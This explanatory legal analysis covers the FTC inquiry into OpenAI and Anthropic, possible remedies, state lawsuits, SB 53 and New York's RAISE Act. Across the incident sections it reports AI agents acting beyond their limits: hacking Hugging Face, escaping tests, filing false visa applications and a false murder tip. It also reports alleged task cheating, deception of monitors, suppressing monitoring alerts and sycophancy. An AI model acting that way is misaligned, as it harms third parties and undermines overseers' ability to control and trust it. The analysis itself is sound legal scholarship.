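President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and Ferguson is one of three other leaders, alongside officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The group has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) describes the group's task as reviewing how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommending how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

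After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department and a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, the Force declared that every AI company must report safety incidents immediately and repair the damage. It called this a national-security duty, not a choice. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish report, adds that the Force expects companies to compensate those affected and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and that it will not tolerate late reports.

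The order probably has no legal force of its own. The President can direct federal officials, but he needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Congress has not given the Force any authority over AI companies. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the Force did not explain how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton said on 17 October that the group was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that no binding rule existed yet.

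Companies will probably comply anyway, because the government buys their products, controls exports of their technology and decides on visas for their staff. Anthropic told the Force that the visa activity had stopped.

The order could still affect the FTC's investigation. Failing to report an incident to the Force does not violate Section 5, although publicly promising to report and then hiding an incident might. In an unfairness case, the order would also make it harder for a company to claim it did not know an incident needed prompt action. The FTC may also learn from the reports where to look. Ferguson will still know at the FTC what he learns at the Force, and his staff can demand the underlying records. A company's lawyers would therefore check that its hurried report to the Force matches what it later swears to the FTC.

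Ferguson's two roles also create a risk for the agency. In 1970 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against a chain of finishing schools because the chairman, while the case was pending, had given a speech that appeared to prejudge it. Clayton has said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", and Ferguson has expressed similar views. Ferguson has spoken about AI agents in general, so a court would probably not disqualify him yet. The rule against prejudging a case applies only when commissioners act as judges, so the FTC can avoid the problem by suing in federal court.

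### Whether a demand can punish speech

Senator Cruz objected in 2023 that the FTC's demand to OpenAI might chill free speech. An AI company could now make the related argument in court that the FTC sent it a demand to punish it for its opinions. The First Amendment forbids officials from retaliating against protected speech, even by using a power they could otherwise lawfully use.

The leading example is *Media Matters v. FTC*. Media Matters, a left-leaning non-profit that monitors conservative media, reported in 2023 that the social network X had placed large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Advertisers left X, and X sued Media Matters. In May 2025 Ferguson's FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand as part of an inquiry into whether groups had organised illegal advertising boycotts. The demand covered Media Matters' dealings with other watchdogs and documents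 from its litigation with X.

Media Matters sued without waiting for the FTC to ask a judge to enforce the demand. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, of the federal district court in Washington, DC, issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the agency from enforcing it. She found that Media Matters would probably succeed in proving retaliation. Her reasons included hostile remarks by Ferguson and people he had hired, the breadth of the demand, and evidence that Media Matters had held back from some reporting since receiving it. The FTC appealed, and in October 2025 the appeals court declined to suspend the injunction during the appeal. The injunction is provisional, so its value to an AI company depends on the outcome of the appeal.

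To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary speaker from continuing, and that the government acted because of the speech. Anthropic could easily show the first, because Amodei's calls for regulation are political speech. A demand of more than 50 pages might meet the second requirement, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is harder to intimidate than a small non-profit, and Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

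The dispute would mostly be about why the FTC issued the demand. Anthropic could point to the President's attacks on the company and on Amodei, whom he called a "perfect little angel" in September, and to Ferguson's remark that requests for regulation set off his alarm bells. Its best evidence could be The Wall Street Journal's report that the official said executives' warnings about human extinction had prompted the investigation. The FTC's position would probably be stronger if the official had cited only the incidents.

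The FTC has good answers to the charge that it is punishing Anthropic for its speech. It sent OpenAI a demand of similar length on the same day, though OpenAI has had much less trouble with the administration. By October both companies had admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave the agency an ordinary reason to ask questions. Investigators may also use speech as evidence without punishing it. If an executive says that a model is dangerous, the FTC can ask what the executive knew and whether the company told customers the same thing.

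Based on the public evidence, the FTC would probably win a challenge to the whole demand. A challenge to particular questions would have a better chance. Requests for incident logs and advertisements are well within the agency's job. A request for Anthropic's correspondence with lawmakers or its donations to political groups would look much more like the one sent to Media Matters, but no such request has been made public.

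If the FTC asked METR for more than its evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, METR would have a stronger argument against the request than either company would. Like Media Matters, it is a non-profit that publishes critical research about powerful companies, and it has no product to advertise. The FTC could justify asking what METR found in OpenAI's logs, but it would have more difficulty explaining why it needed METR's list of donors.

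## What orders, refunds and penalties the FTC could obtain

If the FTC concluded that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken Section 5, it probably could not fine the company for a first offence. The agency's investigations "can result in civil penalties", as ABC News reported in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but penalties normally require something more, such as breaking an earlier order. A first case is more likely to end in an order that controls what the company may claim and perhaps how it tests its models.

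| Outcome | Legal basis | Money the FTC can get |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the investigation | The FTC's discretion | None |
| Consent order | Settlement of a Section 5 complaint | Whatever the company agrees to pay |
| Administrative order | Section 5(b) | None directly |
| Court injunction | Section 13(b) | None since 2021 |
| Consumer refunds | Section 19 | Consumers' losses, usually only after an administrative order |
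| Civil penalties | Sections 5(l) and 5(m) | Up to $53,088 per violation |

### How the FTC gets an order

The FTC can close an investigation quietly or with a warning. In October 2026, its staff began sending letters to 25 companies that sell health plans or find customers for them, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). The letters pointed out advertising claims that might be unlawful but did not accuse anyone.

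In an FTC settlement, the amount a company pays depends on its finances as well as its conduct. In November Riverside Payments, which the FTC accused of deceiving small businesses about fees, agreed to a $32 million judgment but will pay only $600,000 because it cannot afford more. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to argue that they could not afford a judgment of that size.

If the company refuses to settle, the FTC can bring its complaint before an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners, who voted to issue the complaint. If they rule against the company, they issue a cease-and-desist order, and the company can appeal to a federal court. The order normally becomes binding 60 days after the FTC serves it, unless the commission or a court suspends it.

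The FTC can instead ask a federal judge for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. This section covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the FTC could not use it against Shire ViroPharma, a drug company that had stopped the disputed conduct years earlier. An AI company that had withdrawn its claim or repaired its monitoring would make the same argument. The administrative route also covers past conduct, so it may suit the FTC better in such a case.

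### Refunds after *AMG Capital*

For decades the FTC sought refunds and injunctions in the same lawsuits. Section 13(b) was its main way to get money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). In one such case, a court ordered Scott Tucker, who ran a deceptive payday-lending business, to pay $1.27 billion.

In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed a refund award that the FTC had won under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, which govern future conduct rather than compensate for past conduct. Two years after passing it, Congress passed Section 19, which allows refunds under strict conditions. The justices thought Congress would not have set those conditions if the FTC could already get refunds without them.

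Section 19 is now the FTC's main route to refunds. If a company has broken an FTC rule, the agency can sue for refunds immediately. Otherwise it needs a final administrative order and must wait until the company has exhausted its appeals. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". A company that sincerely believed an unsupported safety claim could therefore face an order but might owe no refunds. Section 19 (*15 USC 57b*) also sets a three-year time limit, which the FTC can meet by starting the administrative case within three years of the conduct.

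This process is slow. The FTC's case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, took nearly five years from the complaint to the appeals court's decision. At that pace, a complaint filed against an AI company in early 2027 would not lead to a refund lawsuit until about the end of 2031.

The FTC might also recover little money under Section 19, which doesn't allow punitive damages. People who use a chatbot for free have no payments to refund, and a subscriber who would have paid for it without the safety claim has lost little.

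The FTC has found a partial way around *AMG* by adding claims under other federal laws. Congress often treats a breach of these laws like a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can skip the administrative case. In October, the FTC and 20 states sued Dollar General for allegedly charging more at checkout than the price on the shelf. Crowell & Moring explain that the FTC added a claim under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, arguing that the false prices had led shoppers to disclose financial account information when they paid. The FTC could make the same argument about a parent who entered card details because a sales page falsely called a chatbot safe for children. That would stretch a law aimed mainly at people who trick others out of their bank records, but it would give the FTC more to bargain with.

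In November the rental company Progress Residential and its owner agreed, subject to a court's approval, to provide at least $48.5 million for refunds to settle a case brought under Section 5 and two other federal laws.

### When civil penalties apply

The FTC can't normally get penalties from an advertiser just for deceiving people, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains. The company must also have ignored an order, a rule or a notice.

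The FTC has obtained its largest penalties from companies that broke earlier orders. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order, and Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking a 2011 order. The FTC has announced no order against OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's order was to last 20 years, so if the FTC extended the investigation to Google and found that it had misled users of its AI products about their privacy, Google could face penalties immediately.

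Penalties also apply to companies that knowingly break certain rules and statutes. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) gives examples, including those on telemarketing, online subscriptions, and reviews and testimonials. None of these examples covers AI safety claims, but an AI company could break one by posting fake reviews or hiding the terms of a subscription.

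The FTC can also send a company a notice of penalty offences, which lists practices it has found unlawful in earlier contested cases. A company that knowingly engages in one of those practices after receiving the notice can owe penalties even if it has never been under an order. In 2023 the FTC sent a notice about unsupported product claims to about 670 companies that sold non-prescription drugs, supplements and similar products (FTC, 2023). It based that notice on 13 decisions, including *POM Wonderful* and others about car brakes and petrol.

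The reasoning behind the notice isn't limited to health products, so the FTC could send one to every AI company without proving anything against them. This would cost the FTC little and make unsupported safety claims much riskier, but it would not guarantee penalties. A company that was not a party to the earlier cases can contest their findings, and an AI company would argue that a ruling about petrol has little bearing on how to test a chatbot. The settlements with Workado and other AI sellers would be more relevant, but they can't support a notice, which must rest on contested cases.

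### A hypothetical penalty of $53 million

Suppose an AI company has signed a consent order that forbids it from advertising a failure rate without supporting tests. Two years later, its sales team emails 1,000 hospitals a brochure with an untested failure rate.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations. Agencies normally raise such maximums for inflation every January. They did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the price index they needed, as the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) explains. If each email is one violation, the maximum for 1,000 emails is $53,088,000.

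The company would argue that its one campaign was one violation, with a maximum penalty of $53,088. Reader's Digest made a similar argument after it broke a consent order by mailing imitation cheques and bonds to promote its sweepstakes. It counted six mass mailings, for a maximum of $35,000. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Ass'n, Inc*, Latchum (1980) instead counted each of the 17,940,521 items, because the order banned "distributing" them and sending even one would have broken it. The theoretical maximum was more than $89 billion, but the judge set the penalty at $1.75 million, which was about 10 cents per item and the minimum the government had requested.

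Latchum weighed the company's good or bad faith, the injury to the public, its ability to pay, the benefit it gained and the need to uphold the FTC's authority. Good faith counted against Reader's Digest because FTC staff had told it that the cheques broke the order, but it mailed millions more. It had also never asked the FTC for advice beforehand, although the agency's rules allow a company under an order to do so. The AI company would be in a much better position if it had withdrawn the brochure on the day the FTC complained.

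The government would not have to show that the brochure had misled any hospital. It also would not help the company if the failure rate later proved accurate, because the question would be whether the company had obeyed the order.

The benefit to the company could matter more than the number of emails. Reader's Digest had taken in more than $5 million in subscriptions from the two promotions, roughly three times its penalty. A penalty in the low millions would seem likely if the brochure had brought in $4 million in contracts and the AI company had withdrawn it promptly. The court could set a much higher penalty if the company had ignored warnings for months, since $53 million would not threaten a company worth hundreds of billions. The judge wanted a penalty to be more than a "license fee" for breaking an order.

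The FTC could obtain refunds in addition to penalties. After the supplement seller Daniel Chapter One broke an FTC order, the government asked for a $3,528,000 penalty and about $1.35 million in other monetary relief, according to *United States v. Daniel Chapter One* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2015).

Judges weigh different factors when a company breaks a rule rather than an order. They must consider its culpability, any earlier violations, its ability to pay, the penalty's effect on its business and anything else that justice requires. BakerHostetler's *Seventh Circuit Reminds District Court That Civil Penalty Factors Must All Be Considered* (2025) describes how an appeals court sent back a $28.6 million telemarketing penalty because the trial judge had not discussed ability to pay or the effect on the business. The appeals court rejected the argument that the judge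 should have based the penalty on consumer harm, which is not one of the listed factors.

### How specific an order must be

An order must clearly tell a company what to do before the company can owe penalties for breaking it. The leading case is the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018). LabMD's billing manager had file-sharing software on her computer, against company policy, and the software exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal information of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

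The appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, but it threw out the order. The judges imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had left out some precaution. Each side would call an expert, the experts would disagree, and the order would give the judge no way to decide between them. If the judge sided with the FTC, the agency could return over one precaution after another until the court was running LabMD's business. The judges suggested that an order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable.

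An order that told OpenAI to "maintain reasonable controls over its AI agents" would have the same defect. The FTC would do better to order the company to run a named monitoring system on every test of hacking ability and have an employee review each alert within an hour. But FTC orders often last 20 years, and the named system might be obsolete after one. The company would then have to spend money on a useless monitor or ask the FTC to change the order.

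Lawyers disagree about how far *LabMD* reaches. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* warned that the ruling could affect many consent orders, including those unrelated to data security. Solove and his fellow law professor Woodrow Hartzog called the ruling "quite narrow". It binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can appeal an administrative order wherever it does business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell nationwide, so either could appeal to the Eleventh Circuit.

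A company that signs a consent order gives up that appeal. It could still argue in a later penalty case that the order's wording was too vague, but Reader's Digest lost on this argument, partly because it had suggested the wording itself.

### Conditions an order on safety claims might contain

An order would almost certainly require the company to have evidence before it makes safety claims, as the Workado and IntelliVision orders already do for accuracy claims. That requirement is more specific than the command in *LabMD*, but experts could still disagree about whether a test was good enough. The FTC could reduce such disagreement by requiring the company to test the version it sells and to publish the number of tests and failures beside any failure rate.

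The closest precedent for outside assessments is the FTC's case against Zoom. The FTC alleged in 2020 that the video-call company had misled users about the strength of its encryption. The final order requires an independent assessor, whom the FTC can approve or reject, to examine Zoom's whole security programme every two years. If an AI company made misleading claims about its safeguards, the FTC could ask for similar assessments of the safeguards themselves.

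However, assessments can miss a great deal. In 2017, Facebook's assessor reported that the company's privacy controls were working. The report covered a period in which Facebook had learned that an app developer had improperly passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An assessor of AI safeguards would need access to the company's logs and permission to run its own tests.

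To require incident reports, the FTC could cite its 2018 order against Uber. After agreeing to a settlement, the agency learned that Uber had failed to disclose a 2016 data breach while under investigation, and it rewrote the order to require Uber to report certain future breaches. An AI order would have to define an incident differently, because a definition limited to unauthorised access to computers would include the attack on Hugging Face but not the false murder tip in Philadelphia, which came through a public form. A consent order could also require one company to report incidents immediately, as the Super Intelligence Force has demanded, with a penalty for each failure.

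The most drastic condition is requiring a company to delete its models. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum settled allegations that it had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. It had to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, so that it could not keep profiting from them.

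This precedent fits a broken privacy promise much better than a false safety claim. A model trained on conversations the company had promised not to use is a product of the deception, but if the company only exaggerated how often its model refuses dangerous requests, correcting the advertisement and telling customers would address the deception. Courts require FTC orders to be reasonably related to the violation, so a company ordered to destroy a model over a misleading refusal rate would have good grounds for appeal. The current commissioners are unlikely to seek such an order, since they cancelled the Rytr order as an undue burden on AI innovation.

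## State lawsuits and laws on AI safety claims

Many states can fine a company the first time it deceives consumers, which the FTC usually can't do. Every state has its own ban on deceptive business practices, often modelled on Section 5, and the state's attorney general enforces it. Between June and November 2026, eleven states sued OpenAI under these laws. Most companies that the FTC accuses of false AI claims settle, so the state suits could produce some of the first court rulings on whether calling a chatbot safe is deceptive.

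Those rulings would also interest the FTC. Under Florida's law, judges must give "great weight" to FTC and federal court interpretations of Section 5, and under Arizona's, they may use those interpretations as a guide. Voters elect most state attorneys general, and the President cannot remove any of them, so a state can pursue a case that the White House wants the FTC to drop.

### The eight suits of 14 October

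Florida sued on 1 June, and eight other states filed suits with similar allegations on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) confirms the October count and notes that each state sued in its own courts. Texas sued later in October and California in November.

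Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. One of them, Kris Kobach of Kansas, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where few of the more than 150 AI bills introduced had received a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026).

The states borrowed wording from one another's complaints. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office wrote that minors had become addicted to "a tool that feigns human compassion to collect their data". Iowa used almost the same sentence in October, and Texas repeated much of it two weeks later. Because the complaints overlap, a judge's reasoning in one state will probably appear in the other cases, though no state's courts have to follow another's.

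Arkansas attorney general Tim Griffin filed a 73-page complaint in Faulkner County against eight OpenAI companies. He alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that it had encouraged suicide, reinforced delusions, given bad medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. The complaint relies on the Arkansas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a state law that protects children's privacy online. Under the privacy law, Griffin alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long, a claim that does not depend on what "safe" means.

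### The statements the states rely on

The states quote fairly few of OpenAI's words. Florida began its complaint with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which reads "Built with safety in mind", and responded "Not so", News From The States reports. Arizona cites ChatGPT's "13+" rating in Apple's App Store and the phrase "safe by default", according to *Defective Products*, a Savage Minds opinion piece that quotes the complaint. Idaho's phrase "a safe, teen-appropriate tool that puts safety first" is the state's own summary of the impression OpenAI gave of ChatGPT.

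"Built with safety in mind" is probably the weakest of these as a factual claim, because it describes an aim and OpenAI did build parental controls. The context helps the states, though, because parents read that page to decide whether to let a child use ChatGPT and may reasonably take the phrase to mean that the controls work. "Safe by default" is more definite because it implies that a user is protected without changing any settings.

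The age rating is the most specific claim. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports that, according to the state, the rating indicates that the app contains only infrequent sexual content, violence, drug references and medical information. Apple bases its ratings on developers' answers to a questionnaire, so Arizona can argue that the rating is effectively OpenAI's own statement. A court could test the rating's accuracy by examining a sample of teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI would reply that an age rating describes an app's typical content and is not a promise about every conversation.

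### The facts said to contradict them

The states cite three kinds of evidence that ChatGPT was unsafe. The first is what it has told users. Iowa's petition describes lawsuits by parents who say that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, or assured their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. These are allegations from other cases, so Iowa would have to prove them. It would also need to show that such responses were more than rare failures, because calling a product safe does not mean it never fails.

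The second is ChatGPT's design. Arizona alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make the chatbot "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them even when they are deluded. This may be the states' better argument, because they need not show how often the design led to a death. A company's records can show whether it knew that a design choice made the model agree too readily, and a parent would want to know that before buying a subscription.

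The third is the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. This is much less relevant to what parents were told, because an agent's escape from a security test is weak evidence of how ChatGPT answers a lonely teenager. It fits a broader claim that OpenAI presented itself as a responsible company, but that presentation is closer to puffery.

What OpenAI knew matters more in some of these cases than it would in an FTC case. Arkansas bans *knowingly* making a false representation about a product's characteristics or benefits, although it also has a general ban on deceptive practices. OpenAI will find it hard to say that it had not heard of the problems with chatbots, because state attorneys general have warned AI companies about them. In August 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 44 others wrote to OpenAI and eleven other companies about chatbots' sexual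 conversations with children. That December, 42 attorneys general warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers and linked chatbots to at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* reports that Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, also uses OpenAI's warnings against it, citing statements by the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that getting AI wrong might mean human extinction. These statements help him show that OpenAI took danger seriously, but public warnings complicate his deception case as much as they do the FTC's. The states answer that a warning about a future model gives parents no information about the chatbot their child uses today.

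### What the states want, and OpenAI's answer

Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation, and another $10,000 for each one that harmed an older or disabled person. If a judge counted 10,000 misled Arkansans as 10,000 violations, the basic penalty alone could reach $100 million. The state also wants damages and money returned to users. Other states want OpenAI to delete personal information that they say it collected unlawfully from minors, and to give up the profits it made from young users who were harmed.

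Arkansas also asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. These requests go far beyond correcting an advertisement. Even if Griffin proves that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge in Faulkner County may hesitate to control research in San Francisco on models that nobody in Arkansas can buy. The second request is also too vague to enforce, as the FTC's order in *LabMD* was, because there is no agreed test for whether a model shares human values.

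OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT that many competitors lack, along with parental controls and break reminders. Its spokesperson also said that no system can be perfect and that the company wanted state policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company". If the protections existed when OpenAI made its statements, they could help it show that the statements were true at the time.

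The attorneys general have quoted a less careful answer from Altman. Iowa's Brenna Bird repeated his remark to Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits. A jury might remember the remark, although it isn't an admission that any statement was false.

By early December, neither side had announced a court ruling on whether OpenAI deceived anyone. Griffin's office, which publicises its court victories, had announced none in this case by 3 December, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's Office's *News releases* (2026). OpenAI will probably first ask the judges to dismiss the suits, and at that stage the judges must assume the states' factual allegations are true. An early win for a state would therefore mean that calling a chatbot safe can be deceptive, but would leave open whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

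### The earlier Florida suit and the later Texas suit

Florida's suit is the broadest. The state sued Altman personally as well as five OpenAI entities, and its ten counts include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and strict liability, which can make a seller responsible for a dangerous product even if the seller wasn't careless (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September the state asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case continues.

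Texas also sued Altman under its deceptive-practices law. The lawsuit quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The promise is a weak basis for a consumer case because OpenAI made it seven years before releasing ChatGPT, and few subscribers can have relied on it when they chose a chatbot.

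### California's suit over how OpenAI tests models

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over how it develops and tests models. He argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public*, 2026).

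Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. His second is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also covers other incidents. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta says that its models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The figure of more than 80 is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

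In the October suits, the states accused OpenAI of misleading the people who use its product. Bonta mostly accuses it of endangering people who may never have used it, so he can argue unfairness without proving that anyone believed an OpenAI statement. He also avoids much of the FTC's difficulty over whether Hugging Face counts as a consumer. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, and Bonta's argument that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value follows one that weighs the harm to victims against the usefulness of the conduct.

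According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also alleges deception, arguing that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were misleading because its models "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the monitors meant to catch them. OpenAI would have trouble claiming that statements about its own testing were part of a public debate, because California courts must follow the state supreme court's decision in the Nike case.

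The deception claim could also lead to far larger penalties. California can ask for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Misleading marketing can involve many more violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

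For the unfairness claim, the more important remedy is an order on how OpenAI runs its tests. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to require monitoring and secure test environments. These demands are easier to connect to the alleged wrong than Arkansas's request is, because Bonta is suing over careless testing.

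OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply has some force, since Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents and California has not sued it, but a practice can be careless even if it is common. OpenAI also points to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. These steps would help it argue that the court does not need to order changes, but they do not show that its July tests were reasonable.

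Some of Bonta's evidence also came too late to show foresight. He cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The disclosure supports his argument that the danger continues, but OpenAI's staff could not have relied on it in July.

### SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

The suits against OpenAI rely on general laws that judges must extend to cover AI. California also has a law written for AI companies, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

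SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes more duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

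The law bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and significant risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

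This definition excludes most of what the October suits are about. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to kill himself does terrible harm, but the harm is far below the threshold, so ordinary consumer law covers the claim "safe for teens". SB 53 fits the California suit much better. A company that says it tests its most capable models only in isolated environments is arguably describing how it manages the risk of a model escaping control. Bonta brought neither of his two claims under SB 53, although the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets him base a case on breaches of other laws.

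The bans do not cover a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. If an executive sincerely believes that a model cannot help with weapons but has seen no tests, saying so would meet only the first. If a company ran thorough tests, reported them fairly and later learned that a new trick defeats its safeguards, SB 53 would excuse the original statement. The FTC could still treat it as a false claim, although it would have little reason to sue.

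Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer could break the first ban without owing a penalty. A large developer can also owe a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, even if it never said anything false. Deception law would cover such a failure only if the broken pledge misled somebody.

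### New York's RAISE Act and the comparison with Section 5

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had its own definitions and banned *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements about the required safety documents. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to SB 53. The attorney general can sue a large developer over false statements or missing reports and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

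| | Section 5 | Arkansas's deceptive-practices law | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any commercial claim | Any commercial claim | Claims about catastrophic risk or the company's own framework | Similar to SB 53 |
| Audience | Reasonable consumers | Consumers | Anyone | Anyone |
| Must it affect a purchase or use? | Yes, but often presumed | Depends on the count | No | No |
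| Honest mistake | No defence | Matters for some counts | Excused if also reasonable | Similar to SB 53 |
| Maximum for a first violation | Normally nothing | $10,000 | $1 million | $1 million |

The difference in audience matters for system cards because, under SB 53, the attorney general need not show that a card was a claim to consumers or that buyers care about the risk it describes. The statement must still be materially false or misleading, but the law does not define "materially" or connect it to a purchase. A judge might ask whether an accurate statement would have changed a regulator's or expert's view of the danger.

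The same breadth creates a constitutional problem, because SB 53 also covers statements that aren't made to sell anything, which have stronger First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that false speech has no protection. California can reasonably defend penalties for lies in frameworks and safety reports, because governments have long punished lies in documents that the law requires. Its position would be weaker if it penalised a chief executive for a careless sentence in an interview.

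### What federal preemption could do

Congress could override state law on AI safety claims, but the effect would depend heavily on the wording. A ban on enforcing state laws that specifically regulate AI, like the one the Senate rejected in July 2025, would affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act most, because both apply only to AI developers. General state laws against deception would be more likely to survive.

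The Supreme Court's decision in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008) shows why. Congress had barred states from imposing their own requirements on cigarette advertising "based on smoking and health", but smokers in Maine sued Philip Morris under the state's unfair-practices law, alleging that it had deceived them by calling cigarettes "light". The Court let the suit proceed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Maine was enforcing a general duty not to deceive, which was not specific to smoking. It also found that the FTC's long tolerance of similar claims did not override state law. The October states could likewise argue that they are enforcing a general duty not to deceive when they apply it to a chatbot.

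Their more ambitious requests would be easier to attack. A court order that bans self-improving models is a rule about AI no matter which law it is based on, and the Supreme Court has often treated duties imposed through state lawsuits as requirements that Congress can preempt. California's unfairness claim is more vulnerable than its deception claim for the same reason, because Bonta wants a court to decide how OpenAI must test its models.

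In Executive Order 14365, Trump told his advisers that the legislation they proposed to Congress should not preempt state child-safety laws. That exemption would help the October states with their claims about teenagers, but not California with its suit over testing. The order cannot cancel any state law by itself, but the Justice Department's task force could ask a court to strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Its most plausible argument would be that one state should not set national rules for AI research or compel companies to publish their safety plans.

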